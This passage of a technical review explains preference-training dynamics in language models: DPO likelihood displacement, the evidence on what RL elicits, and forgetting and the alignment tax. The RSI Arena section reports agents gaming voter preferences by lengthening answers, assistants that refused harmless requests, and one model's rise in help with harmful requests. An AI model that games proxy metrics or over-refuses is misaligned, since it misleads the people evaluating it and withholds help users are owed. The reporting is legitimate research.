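$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\, p_v.$$

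This formula doesn't have the factor $p_y$, which made the push tiny for unlikely tokens in the earlier formula, so the push on those tokens is now nearly at full strength.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the model is updated with a step of size 2. Penalising the first token changes the probabilities to roughly 0.48, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.01, so the alternatives gain, as one would hope. Penalising the last token instead changes them to roughly 0.87, 0.09, 0.03 and almost zero. The most likely token gains, and the two middle tokens lose more than half of their probability although they were not penalised. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the most likely of the other options always gains, and they find that the rest tend to lose more when the penalised token was already unlikely.

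In DPO, training the model towards the preferred answer works against this effect. If both answers were single words following the same prompt and the logits could move freely, the updates towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one would cancel for all other words. But longer answers soon diverge, and from then on the two updates apply to different contexts and no longer cancel. Fixed preference datasets make the problem more likely because other models or people wrote the answers, so the model being trained may give both answers a low probability.

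Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on two well-known preference datasets with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rewordings of both all became less likely. The probability moved to the model's most likely token at each position. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than that of the preferred answers had risen during supervised fine-tuning. A model that concentrates this much probability on its most likely tokens tends to repeat phrases, which is the problem Welleck and colleagues had used penalties to fix.

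Evidence from training with checkable rewards is consistent with this. When Tang and colleagues strengthened the penalty on the most likely tokens in wrong answers, entropy rose, and when they strengthened it on the least likely tokens, entropy fell. This is also a reason to sample answers from the model being trained, as RLHF with a reward model does. The model usually gives a fair amount of probability to the answers it samples, so a penalty can redistribute that probability.

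In DPO, as in the reward model's training, each push weakens as the pair becomes better separated, but at common settings it weakens only slightly. In the example where the rejected answer's probability fell tenfold, with β at 0.1, the push would have eased only from 0.50 to 0.46 of its maximum. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, traces the problem to this, since rejected answers that the model already finds easy to rule out continue to exert a large and noisy push. On this account, the problem comes from unregulated penalties rather than from learning from preferences as such.

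Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to train the model, before DPO, to imitate the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. This made the rejected answers likely enough for a later penalty to work properly. After this imitation stage, the model was slightly worse than one trained in the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% when judged by ChatGPT and 60% when judged by Anthropic's Claude.

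## Why can a small amount of feedback improve answers so quickly?

InstructGPT, which relied on about 40 contractors, is the best-known case of a large improvement from a little feedback. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

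For the largest model, the extra training added less than 2% to the computing used to pre-train GPT-3. Pre-training had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Training on the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning took 60.

Some of the gain came from the demonstrations rather than from human judgements. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained on the demonstrations alone in 73% of comparisons, which better measures what the rankings added. The kind of data mattered more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues trained two other copies of GPT-3, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on a similar number from T0. Both are collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. People rated these copies slightly below the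 model trained on only 13,000 demonstrations, because those demonstrations answered the sort of request that customers made.

InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, it added invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence on general truthfulness is weaker. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. According to the paper's detailed results, the improvements were small but significant, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

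OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* had already shown the same pattern, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback beating an imitation-trained model about ten times larger. Although all the feedback concerned Reddit posts, the 6.7-billion-parameter model also summarised news articles well. After an adjustment for length, people rated its summaries above the human-written ones that came with the articles.

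Such quick gains have three main explanations, which can all be true at once. The model may already be able to write the good answer, people may be able to judge answers they could not write, and the model may need only a small change.

### The model can often write the good answer already

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It argues that the training can teach the model little that is new because it uses less than 2% as much computing and data as pre-training.

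The rankings contain far too little information to teach a model medicine or history, but they may contain enough to indicate which of the things it can already write are the ones people want. Ranking nine answers means choosing one of 362,880 possible orders, which conveys at most 18.5 bits. Even if the contractors had ranked nine answers for every one of the 33,000 prompts, the rankings would contain at most about 76 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of some 13,000 words. Disagreement among contractors lowers the useful amount further.

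Prompting provides more direct evidence. Ouyang and colleagues also put a few examples of good behaviour in front of each request to GPT-3, which changes none of the model's parameters. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, those rates imply score gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap between the two models.

The most thorough tests are of models trained with checkable answers instead of human feedback, because a program can mark hundreds of attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training, using problems in mathematics, programming and image understanding. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each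 had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

A model with that many attempts might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers that the base model rarely reached. They looked at 25 school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection that the model had solved, but in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one of its solutions was sound. On only two problems, they also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these were among its most likely outputs. The base model could also solve nearly all the competition problems that the trained model could solve.

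*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model failed these problems when it always took its most likely next token. When it sampled its answers instead, it got them right 23.5% of the time on average and solved every one within 64 attempts.

Training can easily find an answer that the model already gives fairly often, and can make it more likely with only a small penalty. If a model solves a problem 23.5% of the time, a batch of eight samples will contain at least one correct answer about 88% of the time. To make a single answer with that probability certain, training must multiply its probability by 4.3. Under a KL penalty with β at 0.1, this reduces the reward by 0.1 × log 4.3, or about 0.14 points. For an answer with a starting probability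 of one in a million, the reduction would be 1.4 points, and training would almost never sample it.

Even so, the training in these experiments left much of the base models' existing ability unreliable. Yue and colleagues ran six algorithms on the same problems, and in every case the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt remained more than 40 percentage points below the share of problems the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

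### Can training add an ability that was not there?

Yue and colleagues concluded that current training with checkable rewards makes a model more reliable on problems its base model can already sometimes solve, but does not enable it to solve new ones. Several later groups disagree.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the model's estimated chance of success is 1/8. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is then so close to 1 that more training on that problem can hardly raise it. Further training instead concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and makes it less likely to solve problems that it could solve only rarely. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes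 through the data raised single-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so fewer were solvable overall. When they trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Every answer in that training was penalised, so the gain came entirely from discouraging wrong answers.

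These counts do not establish that the model acquired an entirely new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may have been able to solve some of the "new" problems. The gains were also small. The group's best method raised pass@256 on the AIME 2025 competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three problems out of 30, and on three larger benchmarks it either matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point.

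*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a new ability, using a puzzle adapted from a 2010 computer game. The model has to write a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, for example by accepting every robot whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. Sun and colleagues invented the notation for these programs, so it could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, solved none of the problems in this family in 128 attempts.

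Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward failed because GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same problem, and there are none when every answer fails. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Training with partial credit alone stalled after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions, but the model had begun to produce them occasionally. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

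This result weakens Yue and colleagues' conclusion but confirms the limit behind it, which is that feedback cannot select an answer the model never produces. Partial credit avoided this limit by rewarding steps towards an answer. Human rankings may sometimes do the same, since a person can rank four wrong answers by how close they come. However, Sun and colleagues did not test human judges, and their partial credit came from an exact check of each program. In another set of tasks, on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder problems and new combinations of familiar ones, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

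The type of task may also matter. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with a search tool on 200 questions, rewarding only correct final answers. Some questions required a chain of searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Of 100 test questions of this kind, the original model could answer 77 within 64 attempts and the trained model 81. Both models solved 84 mathematics problems without the tool, and the training had not included such problems.

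The gain of four comes from five questions won and one lost. If wins and losses were equally likely, a result at least that good would occur about 11% of the time. Zhai and colleagues' comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model that imitated expert searches for the same 200 questions could answer 73 of the chained test questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning could answer nine that the imitator could not, and the imitator could answer one that the other model could not. Yue and colleagues had found that imitation can widen a model's range when the examples come from a much stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Such examples contain answers that the learner might never have produced.

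*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* illustrates the effect of training length. Short training mostly taught its model to put answers in the required format. A further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking, a modest improvement in reasoning. InstructGPT's quick gains resemble the short runs more than the long ones. The evidence therefore suggests that, for most uses of RLHF, feedback mainly makes existing abilities reliable, and that a better first answer does not show that the model can solve more problems than before.

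### A person can judge an answer without being able to write it

People can often recognise quality that they cannot produce, so their feedback can improve a model beyond the standard of their own writing. In a 2017 experiment, for example, people used feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody could easily have demonstrated to it.

Sampling several answers makes this ability more valuable. If a model writes a good answer one time in four, there is a 92% chance that at least one of nine answers to a prompt is good, and the rater only has to notice it. The reward model needs relatively few examples because pre-training already lets it distinguish a polite sentence from a rude one. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgements they had never seen 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for contractors whose judgements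 they had trained on.

The summaries come closest to demonstrating this directly. Raters preferred the trained models' summaries to those written by Reddit users, so feedback took the models beyond the examples they had first imitated. But OpenAI acknowledges that people could have written better summaries. For a proper test, researchers would pay people for the same number of hours either to write excellent summaries or to compare the model's, then train one model on each set of data. OpenAI did not do this because of the cost. The results therefore show that training on people's judgements works well, but not how much of its advantage over training on written examples comes from judging being easier than writing.

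InstructGPT also improved on tasks where it had received very little feedback. More than 96% of its training data was in English and only a tiny part concerned code, yet the model became better at following instructions in French and answering questions about programs. Raters cannot have corrected these answers one by one, so feedback on English requests probably strengthened a general tendency to follow instructions, which the model could apply to the French and programming it had learned in pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues gave only selected examples of these improvements and did not measure them.

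The advantage of judging answers over writing them shrinks as answers become harder to check. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip judgements for which they lacked the expertise. OpenAI says that collecting enough judgements would be slow when an answer takes a person a lot of research to verify, and suggests giving raters tools to help them. For tasks that are easy to check, a program can test a solution in moments even if neither the program nor the person who wrote it could have found that solution. This is partly why training with verifiable rewards has worked so well in mathematics and programming.

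### How little has to change

A small change may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. Two studies from 2023 made this idea popular. LIMA trained a large base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. It argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training and that later training mainly teaches the style and format of a good answer, a claim known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. URIAL put a few example answers in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. It also compared base models with their trained versions token by token and found that most of the large differences were in stylistic words, such as those that open an answer or link its parts.

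*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) bases an experiment on this observation. A large base model writes an answer, but whenever the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, a small trained model supplies the next word before the large model continues. The small model writes about 10% of the text.

One problem asks how many students failed to make a basketball team if 39 girls and 4 boys tried out and 26 of them got through. The 70-billion-parameter base model of Meta's Llama 2 gave the wrong answer, 21, without any working. With help, it began with a friendly offer to assist, which the small model had started. The small model later supplied the words "So, let's", after which the large model worked through the problem and reached the right answer, 17. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, for three families of models:

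| Family | Large base model | Small trained model | The two together | Large trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 10.0 | 25.5 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 6.7 | 63.8 | 74.6 | 85.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 18.8 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 14.1 |

In each family, the two models did better together than either did alone. The small Llama model could not have supplied the missing arithmetic, since it solved only a quarter of the problems on its own. *RL capability gains might mostly come from better self-elicitation*, a forum post about the experiment, interprets this result as a sign that training mainly helps a model use abilities it already has.

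That reading calls for some caution. The base models scored very low partly because Fei and colleagues gave them instructions without examples, and base models often fail to follow bare instructions. The small models had been through all of post-training, so the results do not separate the effect of human feedback from that of demonstrations. For Gemma, the fully trained large model still beat the pair by nearly 11 percentage points, so a few well-placed words evidently did not replace all of the large model's training.

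Calling the change "superficial" is also misleading. The phrase "So, let's" determined whether the model reasoned before answering, even though it looks like a matter of style. A model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones, so changing one word in ten can alter everything that follows. The small number of changed tokens shows that training can be efficient, but the effect on the answer can still be large.

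Other researchers count changed parameters instead of changed words. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a model and allowed training to adjust it only in a few fixed ways. Each of the model's weight matrices, the large tables that hold its parameters, changes according to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, and $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$ that picks out its most important directions. The matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share.

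With 13 such numbers, 26 bytes in total, reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%. Training the model to imitate worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues argue that a demonstration pushes the model to reproduce every token, including details irrelevant to correctness. Pass-or-fail marks on four answers convey at most four bits, but all of that information concerns success, and accidental features of the answers average out over many samples.

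The improvement from 76% may overstate what the model learned about arithmetic. In a second experiment, where Morris and colleagues took the starting scores from another group, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K and reached 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The difference between the two starting scores suggests that how the questions are asked and marked matters a good deal, and some of the gain from 76% may come from learning the expected format. Training 13 parameters still raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

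The starting model matters too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions. For a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, training 196 parameters achieved about 29% of the gain from full training, and training 392 achieved 70%. Qwen models also needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, perhaps because their pre-training included similar problems. Larger models needed smaller changes, as expected if they already had more of the ability.

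When training can change every parameter, it changes far more than 13 of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alters 5–30% of a model's parameters and leaves the rest effectively unchanged. The changes are spread across nearly all the weight matrices. Runs with different data, algorithms or random starting points change many of the same parameters, more than would be expected by chance. The paper suggests that so few parameters change because the model trains on text close to what it would have produced anyway, and it finds that the KL penalty has little to do with it. The change is therefore small relative to the size of the model, but it is not a separate layer that an engineer could remove.

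### What a few hundred votes can do

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much a very small amount of human feedback could improve a model. Ten AI agents, each running on a different advanced model, first had up to six days to turn the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model into an assistant. All ten produced one that worked. Visitors to a website then asked questions, read two anonymous answers side by side and voted for the better one. Each agent received the questions, answers and votes from the 213 to 276 comparisons that included its assistant, and had three more days to improve it.

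Huang and colleagues held a second round of voting and measured each model against NVIDIA's own trained version, which took part in both rounds. After an adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten models had moved closer to NVIDIA's version. The median gain was 28 points on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, enough to raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 54%. The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained gained the most, going from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind. Its expected share of the votes against that version rose from about 23% to 45%.

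That model had been giving very short answers, and its median length rose from 61 tokens to 508. A few hundred votes are enough to reveal such a fault, and it was easy to fix because the model could already write longer answers. The agents also found answers that broke off early, repeated themselves or refused harmless requests. Some agents simply pursued what voters liked. One concluded that length was "the only lever" and encouraged longer answers, and another relied on a reward model that, by the agent's own measurements, predicted votes about as well as length did. Length does not explain every gain, though. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed about as long as before.

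No agents in the experiment received the extra three days without the votes, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the additional time and computing. Each agent also ran only once. The result is consistent with rapid learning from a few hundred judgements, but it is much weaker evidence than InstructGPT's comparison of models with and without the rankings.

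Scores on standard tests of ability hardly moved. Huang and colleagues measured progress as a percentage of the distance from the base model's score to that of NVIDIA's trained version, and the median change was two percentage points. Scores rose a little for instruction-following and chat, and fell a little for knowledge and code. Across the ten models, gains in votes had no clear relation to gains on the tests. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 percentage points on this measure, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs read. Its score on a test of how much help a model gives with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

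## Does the model lose knowledge, or only stop showing it?

In the RSI Arena experiment, models retrained on a few hundred votes scored slightly lower on tests of knowledge and code. A lower score can mean that training has destroyed some knowledge, or only that the model no longer shows it.

Suppose a model wrote limericks before post-training and now answers every request for a poem in free verse. If it still writes a limerick when asked specifically for one, training has changed only its default. If it fails when asked, but writes limericks again after brief training on a related task, such as telling limericks from sonnets, the network still held the skill but requests no longer triggered it. If it can't write one even after that, training has probably overwritten the skill.

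| What training did | Neutral prompt | Explicit request | Brief training on a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the default | Fails | Works | Not needed |
| Put the skill out of reach of requests | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Overwrote the skill | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last test is hard to run fairly, because further training can teach a skill as well as uncover one the model already had. A quick recovery is better evidence than a slow one that the model kept the skill. Researchers can also look for the knowledge in the model's internal activity, but finding it there does not show that the model can use it.

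### What InstructGPT lost

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that training on human feedback made GPT-3 worse at several standard language tests. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. The term reflects a concern, which OpenAI noted when it released InstructGPT, that developers may avoid a safety method that makes their models worse at tasks people care about.

The losses appeared on four tests. SQuADv2 asks questions about a passage, DROP asks for counting and comparison within a paragraph, HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and the fourth test is translation from French to English. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, first without and then with worked examples in the prompt:

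| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Human feedback | Human feedback and pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

Worked examples show the model what kind of answer to give, so they are a rough version of the explicit request. On DROP, the model trained only on demonstrations scored 12 points below GPT-3 without examples but no lower with them, so it had kept the ability and changed only how it answered by default. Examples also doubled the score of the model trained on human feedback, but it still scored more than seven points below GPT-3. In translation, examples barely helped, and a gap of 13 points remained.

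Even that gap does not prove that the model forgot any French, because the scoring programs compare an answer with a reference and so also penalise a change of style. For one DROP question about which age group was the second largest, the expected answer is "25 to 44". The correct reply "The second most common age group was 25 to 44" earns only about half marks by simple word overlap.

Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to keep some pre-training going during the reinforcement learning. With $J$ as the penalised reward from before, the new objective is

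$$J_{\text{mixed}} = J + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log p_{\text{now}}(x)\big],$$

where $x$ is a passage from GPT-3's pre-training data and γ, which they set to 27.8, is the weight of the extra term. Each update then pushes the model towards answers with a high reward and also towards predicting ordinary text well. They used eight passages for every answer that the model wrote, which doubled the training time. As the last column shows, most of the losses shrank, and the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before.

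A heavier KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pre-training text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times its usual value, the model still lost performance on DROP and SQuADv2, and its reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the model with its starting point only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does not directly penalise getting worse at French. The pre-training text covers far more than those prompts do.

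### Larger models and GPT-4's exams

Anthropic's first large study of RLHF gave more favourable results. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of several sizes without mixing in pre-training text. The small models got much worse on average across seven tests of knowledge and common sense, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it contained some. We would expect this if feedback, like examples in the prompt, brought out an ability without increasing or reducing it. The exception was TriviaQA, a factual quiz, on which even the large models did not improve.

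The 52-billion-parameter model also became better at programming, although the feedback it was trained on contained almost no code. It solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts up to 100, unlike the models trained on checkable answers that fell behind their starting models at high pass@k. The gains were modest, and the starting model did slightly better than the trained one when given a good prompt.

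Size alone cannot explain these results, because the InstructGPT model that got so much worse at translation had 175 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues mention that their comparisons came mostly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited models of that size. They also mention that their multiple-choice questions listed the options in the prompt, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

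OpenAI (2023) made a similar comparison in its GPT-4 technical report. Across a set of exams, the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it, though its confidence then matched its accuracy less closely. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. The averages rule out a large general loss of the knowledge that exams test, but they would not reveal a loss in a field that no exam covered, or in a skill such as imitating an unusual style.

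### Forgetting under reinforcement learning and under imitation

More recent studies compare how much forgetting different kinds of post-training cause. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same prompts, using language tasks and simulated robots. It covers dozens of models trained with each method, because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but caused substantial forgetting, while reinforcement learning improved it by a similar amount with much less forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence.

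Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less than imitating demonstrations does, because it trains on answers the model already gives. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, one with a starting probability of 0.3 and the other with 0.001. Reinforcement learning will nearly always find the first, and training the model to always give it produces a KL divergence from the starting model of log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. If a demonstrator happened to write the second, training the model to always give that answer produces a divergence of log(1/0.001), or about 6.9.

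On this account, the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm. *RL's Razor* found that supervised fine-tuning could beat reinforcement learning, but only with demonstrations from an idealised source. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that, across several tasks and models, supervised fine-tuning led to more forgetting than reinforcement learning when a larger Llama model wrote the demonstrations. It attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews later experiments in which supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when the training text was close to what the model itself would write.

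Imitation can even outperform reinforcement learning when the teacher and student are well matched. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the demonstrations came from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more from imitating them than did Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside the training tasks, the Qwen model trained by imitation beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

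Distance from the starting point does not fully explain forgetting either. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned to answer science questions, focusing on its circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly. The KL divergence between the models' outputs did not fully predict how much they forgot.

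*Retaining by Doing* used checkable answers throughout, and the other comparisons also tested learning a defined task rather than pleasing human raters, so their results may not apply directly to human feedback. In the InstructGPT experiments, the model trained on human feedback lost more in reading comprehension and translation than the one trained only on demonstrations. The comparison is imperfect because the first model had also trained on demonstrations before reinforcement learning began. Even so, a reward model trained on people's preferences may pull a model further from its old abilities than a check of the final answer does.

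### Averaging the old and new weights

A cheap way to reduce forgetting is to average the parameters of the model before and after RLHF:

$$W_{\text{average}} = \alpha W_{\text{before}} + (1-\alpha) W_{\text{after}}.$$

Suppose α is the weight given to the old model when averaging. If a parameter was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after it, setting α to 0.5 gives 0.25. A larger α recovers more of the old abilities but loses more of what the model learned from feedback. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax, meaning the loss of old abilities, grew as the reward rose, and that averaging gave the best trade-off of the remedies it compared. Another of those remedies, replaying old data during training, resembles Ouyang and colleagues' approach. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the scores on language tests.

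The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging a pre-trained model with its instruction-trained version can improve both alignment and calibration. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examines this effect. Developers also merge models trained for different tasks. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that simple averaging lowered performance by 22% for models trained by supervised fine-tuning and by 17% for models trained by reinforcement learning. A method called TIES, which resolves conflicts between the models' changes before combining them, reduced these losses to 19% and 7.1%, respectively.

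Averaging works as a repair, but it cannot show whether the trained model had forgotten anything, because the averaged parameters come partly from a model that never lost the knowledge.

### What a penalty leaves behind

A model can even learn text from being penalised for producing it. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested this with random passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26. Since the passwords were random, the model could not have known them from pre-training.

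Roger used DPO to train a small model, Pythia-160M, to avoid 2,560 of these passwords after the word "regular". The model then learned to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse". The other 5% appeared only in examples that trained the model to avoid them. If the penalties had left no usable trace, the model would have given this 5% no more than chance probability after "reverse".

At its peak, the probability of each correct token was on average 13% above chance, about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. This was consistent over eight runs but far too small for the model to recite a password. To get the effect, Roger had to use the two prefixes and freeze half of the network while the model learned which passwords to avoid. Even then, it appeared only in some models, and only when less than a quarter of the passwords were missing from the "reverse" training. The experiment shows that information can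 pass from penalised text into another context, but not that this happens to any important extent in ordinary RLHF. Roger distinguishes this effect from most jailbreaks, prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training, because those usually bring out material that the base model could already write.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for suppressed knowledge in a more realistic model, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta post-trained it with demonstrations, selection of the best samples, and DPO, but without reinforcement learning. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the trained model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. A random Republican tweet scored higher along this direction than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

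Tam tested the model before and after post-training on 84 openings such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the trained model's from −0.01 to 0.39. Their completions differed in the same way. After "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in that organisation's voice, while the trained model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

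Tam also split the internal activity into thousands of features and identified five that responded to recognisable political talking points. Some of the openings activated these features in the base model, but none did in the trained model. When Tam added such features to the activity, the base model's text became partisan but the trained model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan knowledge in place but disconnected it from the output.

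The strongest evidence that the knowledge survived is that researchers found the direction in the trained model. In the earlier work, pushing the trained model's activity along this direction also made it reverse its stance and write partisan text. The narrower range of scores is harder to interpret, because Tam fitted the scale to the trained model and acknowledges that it may not measure partisanship in the base model. The openings also test only what the model writes by default, since none of them was a request to argue for a party.

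### When asking no longer works

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested requests directly. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. The questions cover six such contrasts, including individual against group and hierarchy against equality. They trained 12 copies of a model, one towards each side of each contrast, and then tested them on questions kept out of training.

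They measured three things. The default is how often a copy picks the trained side when the prompt favours neither. Steerability is the share of questions on which it follows an instruction to take either side. Recognition is the share on which it can match each answer to a description of the value behind it. For Llama 3.1, supervised fine-tuning and then a second round of training on recognition questions gave these averages, in per cent:

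| | Default on trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 88 | 76 |
| After training towards one side | 100 | 0.9 | 11 |
| After recognition training | 90 | 95 | 94 |

Steerability fell quickly, to 27% after 48 updates. Dierking and colleagues had left all questions about work and family out of training, but steerability on those also fell to about 1%.

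RLHF and DPO had similar effects. The team marked the answer from the chosen side as the better one instead of collecting preferences from human raters. Under RLHF, Llama 3.1 picked the trained side by default on 52% of questions at β = 0.2 and on 90% at β = 0.02. Steerability fell during training at every β, and faster when β was small. These models often gave little probability to either of the two answer letters, so the figures are rougher than those for supervised fine-tuning. For GPT-4.1 mini under DPO, steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05.

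Disagreement among raters gave only limited protection against a one-sided default. When the team reversed a quarter of the preferences, the reward model still favoured the majority's choice on nearly every question. At the smallest β, the default was about as one-sided as with unanimous preferences (93% compared with 92%). With preferences split 55 to 45, the figure was 70%.

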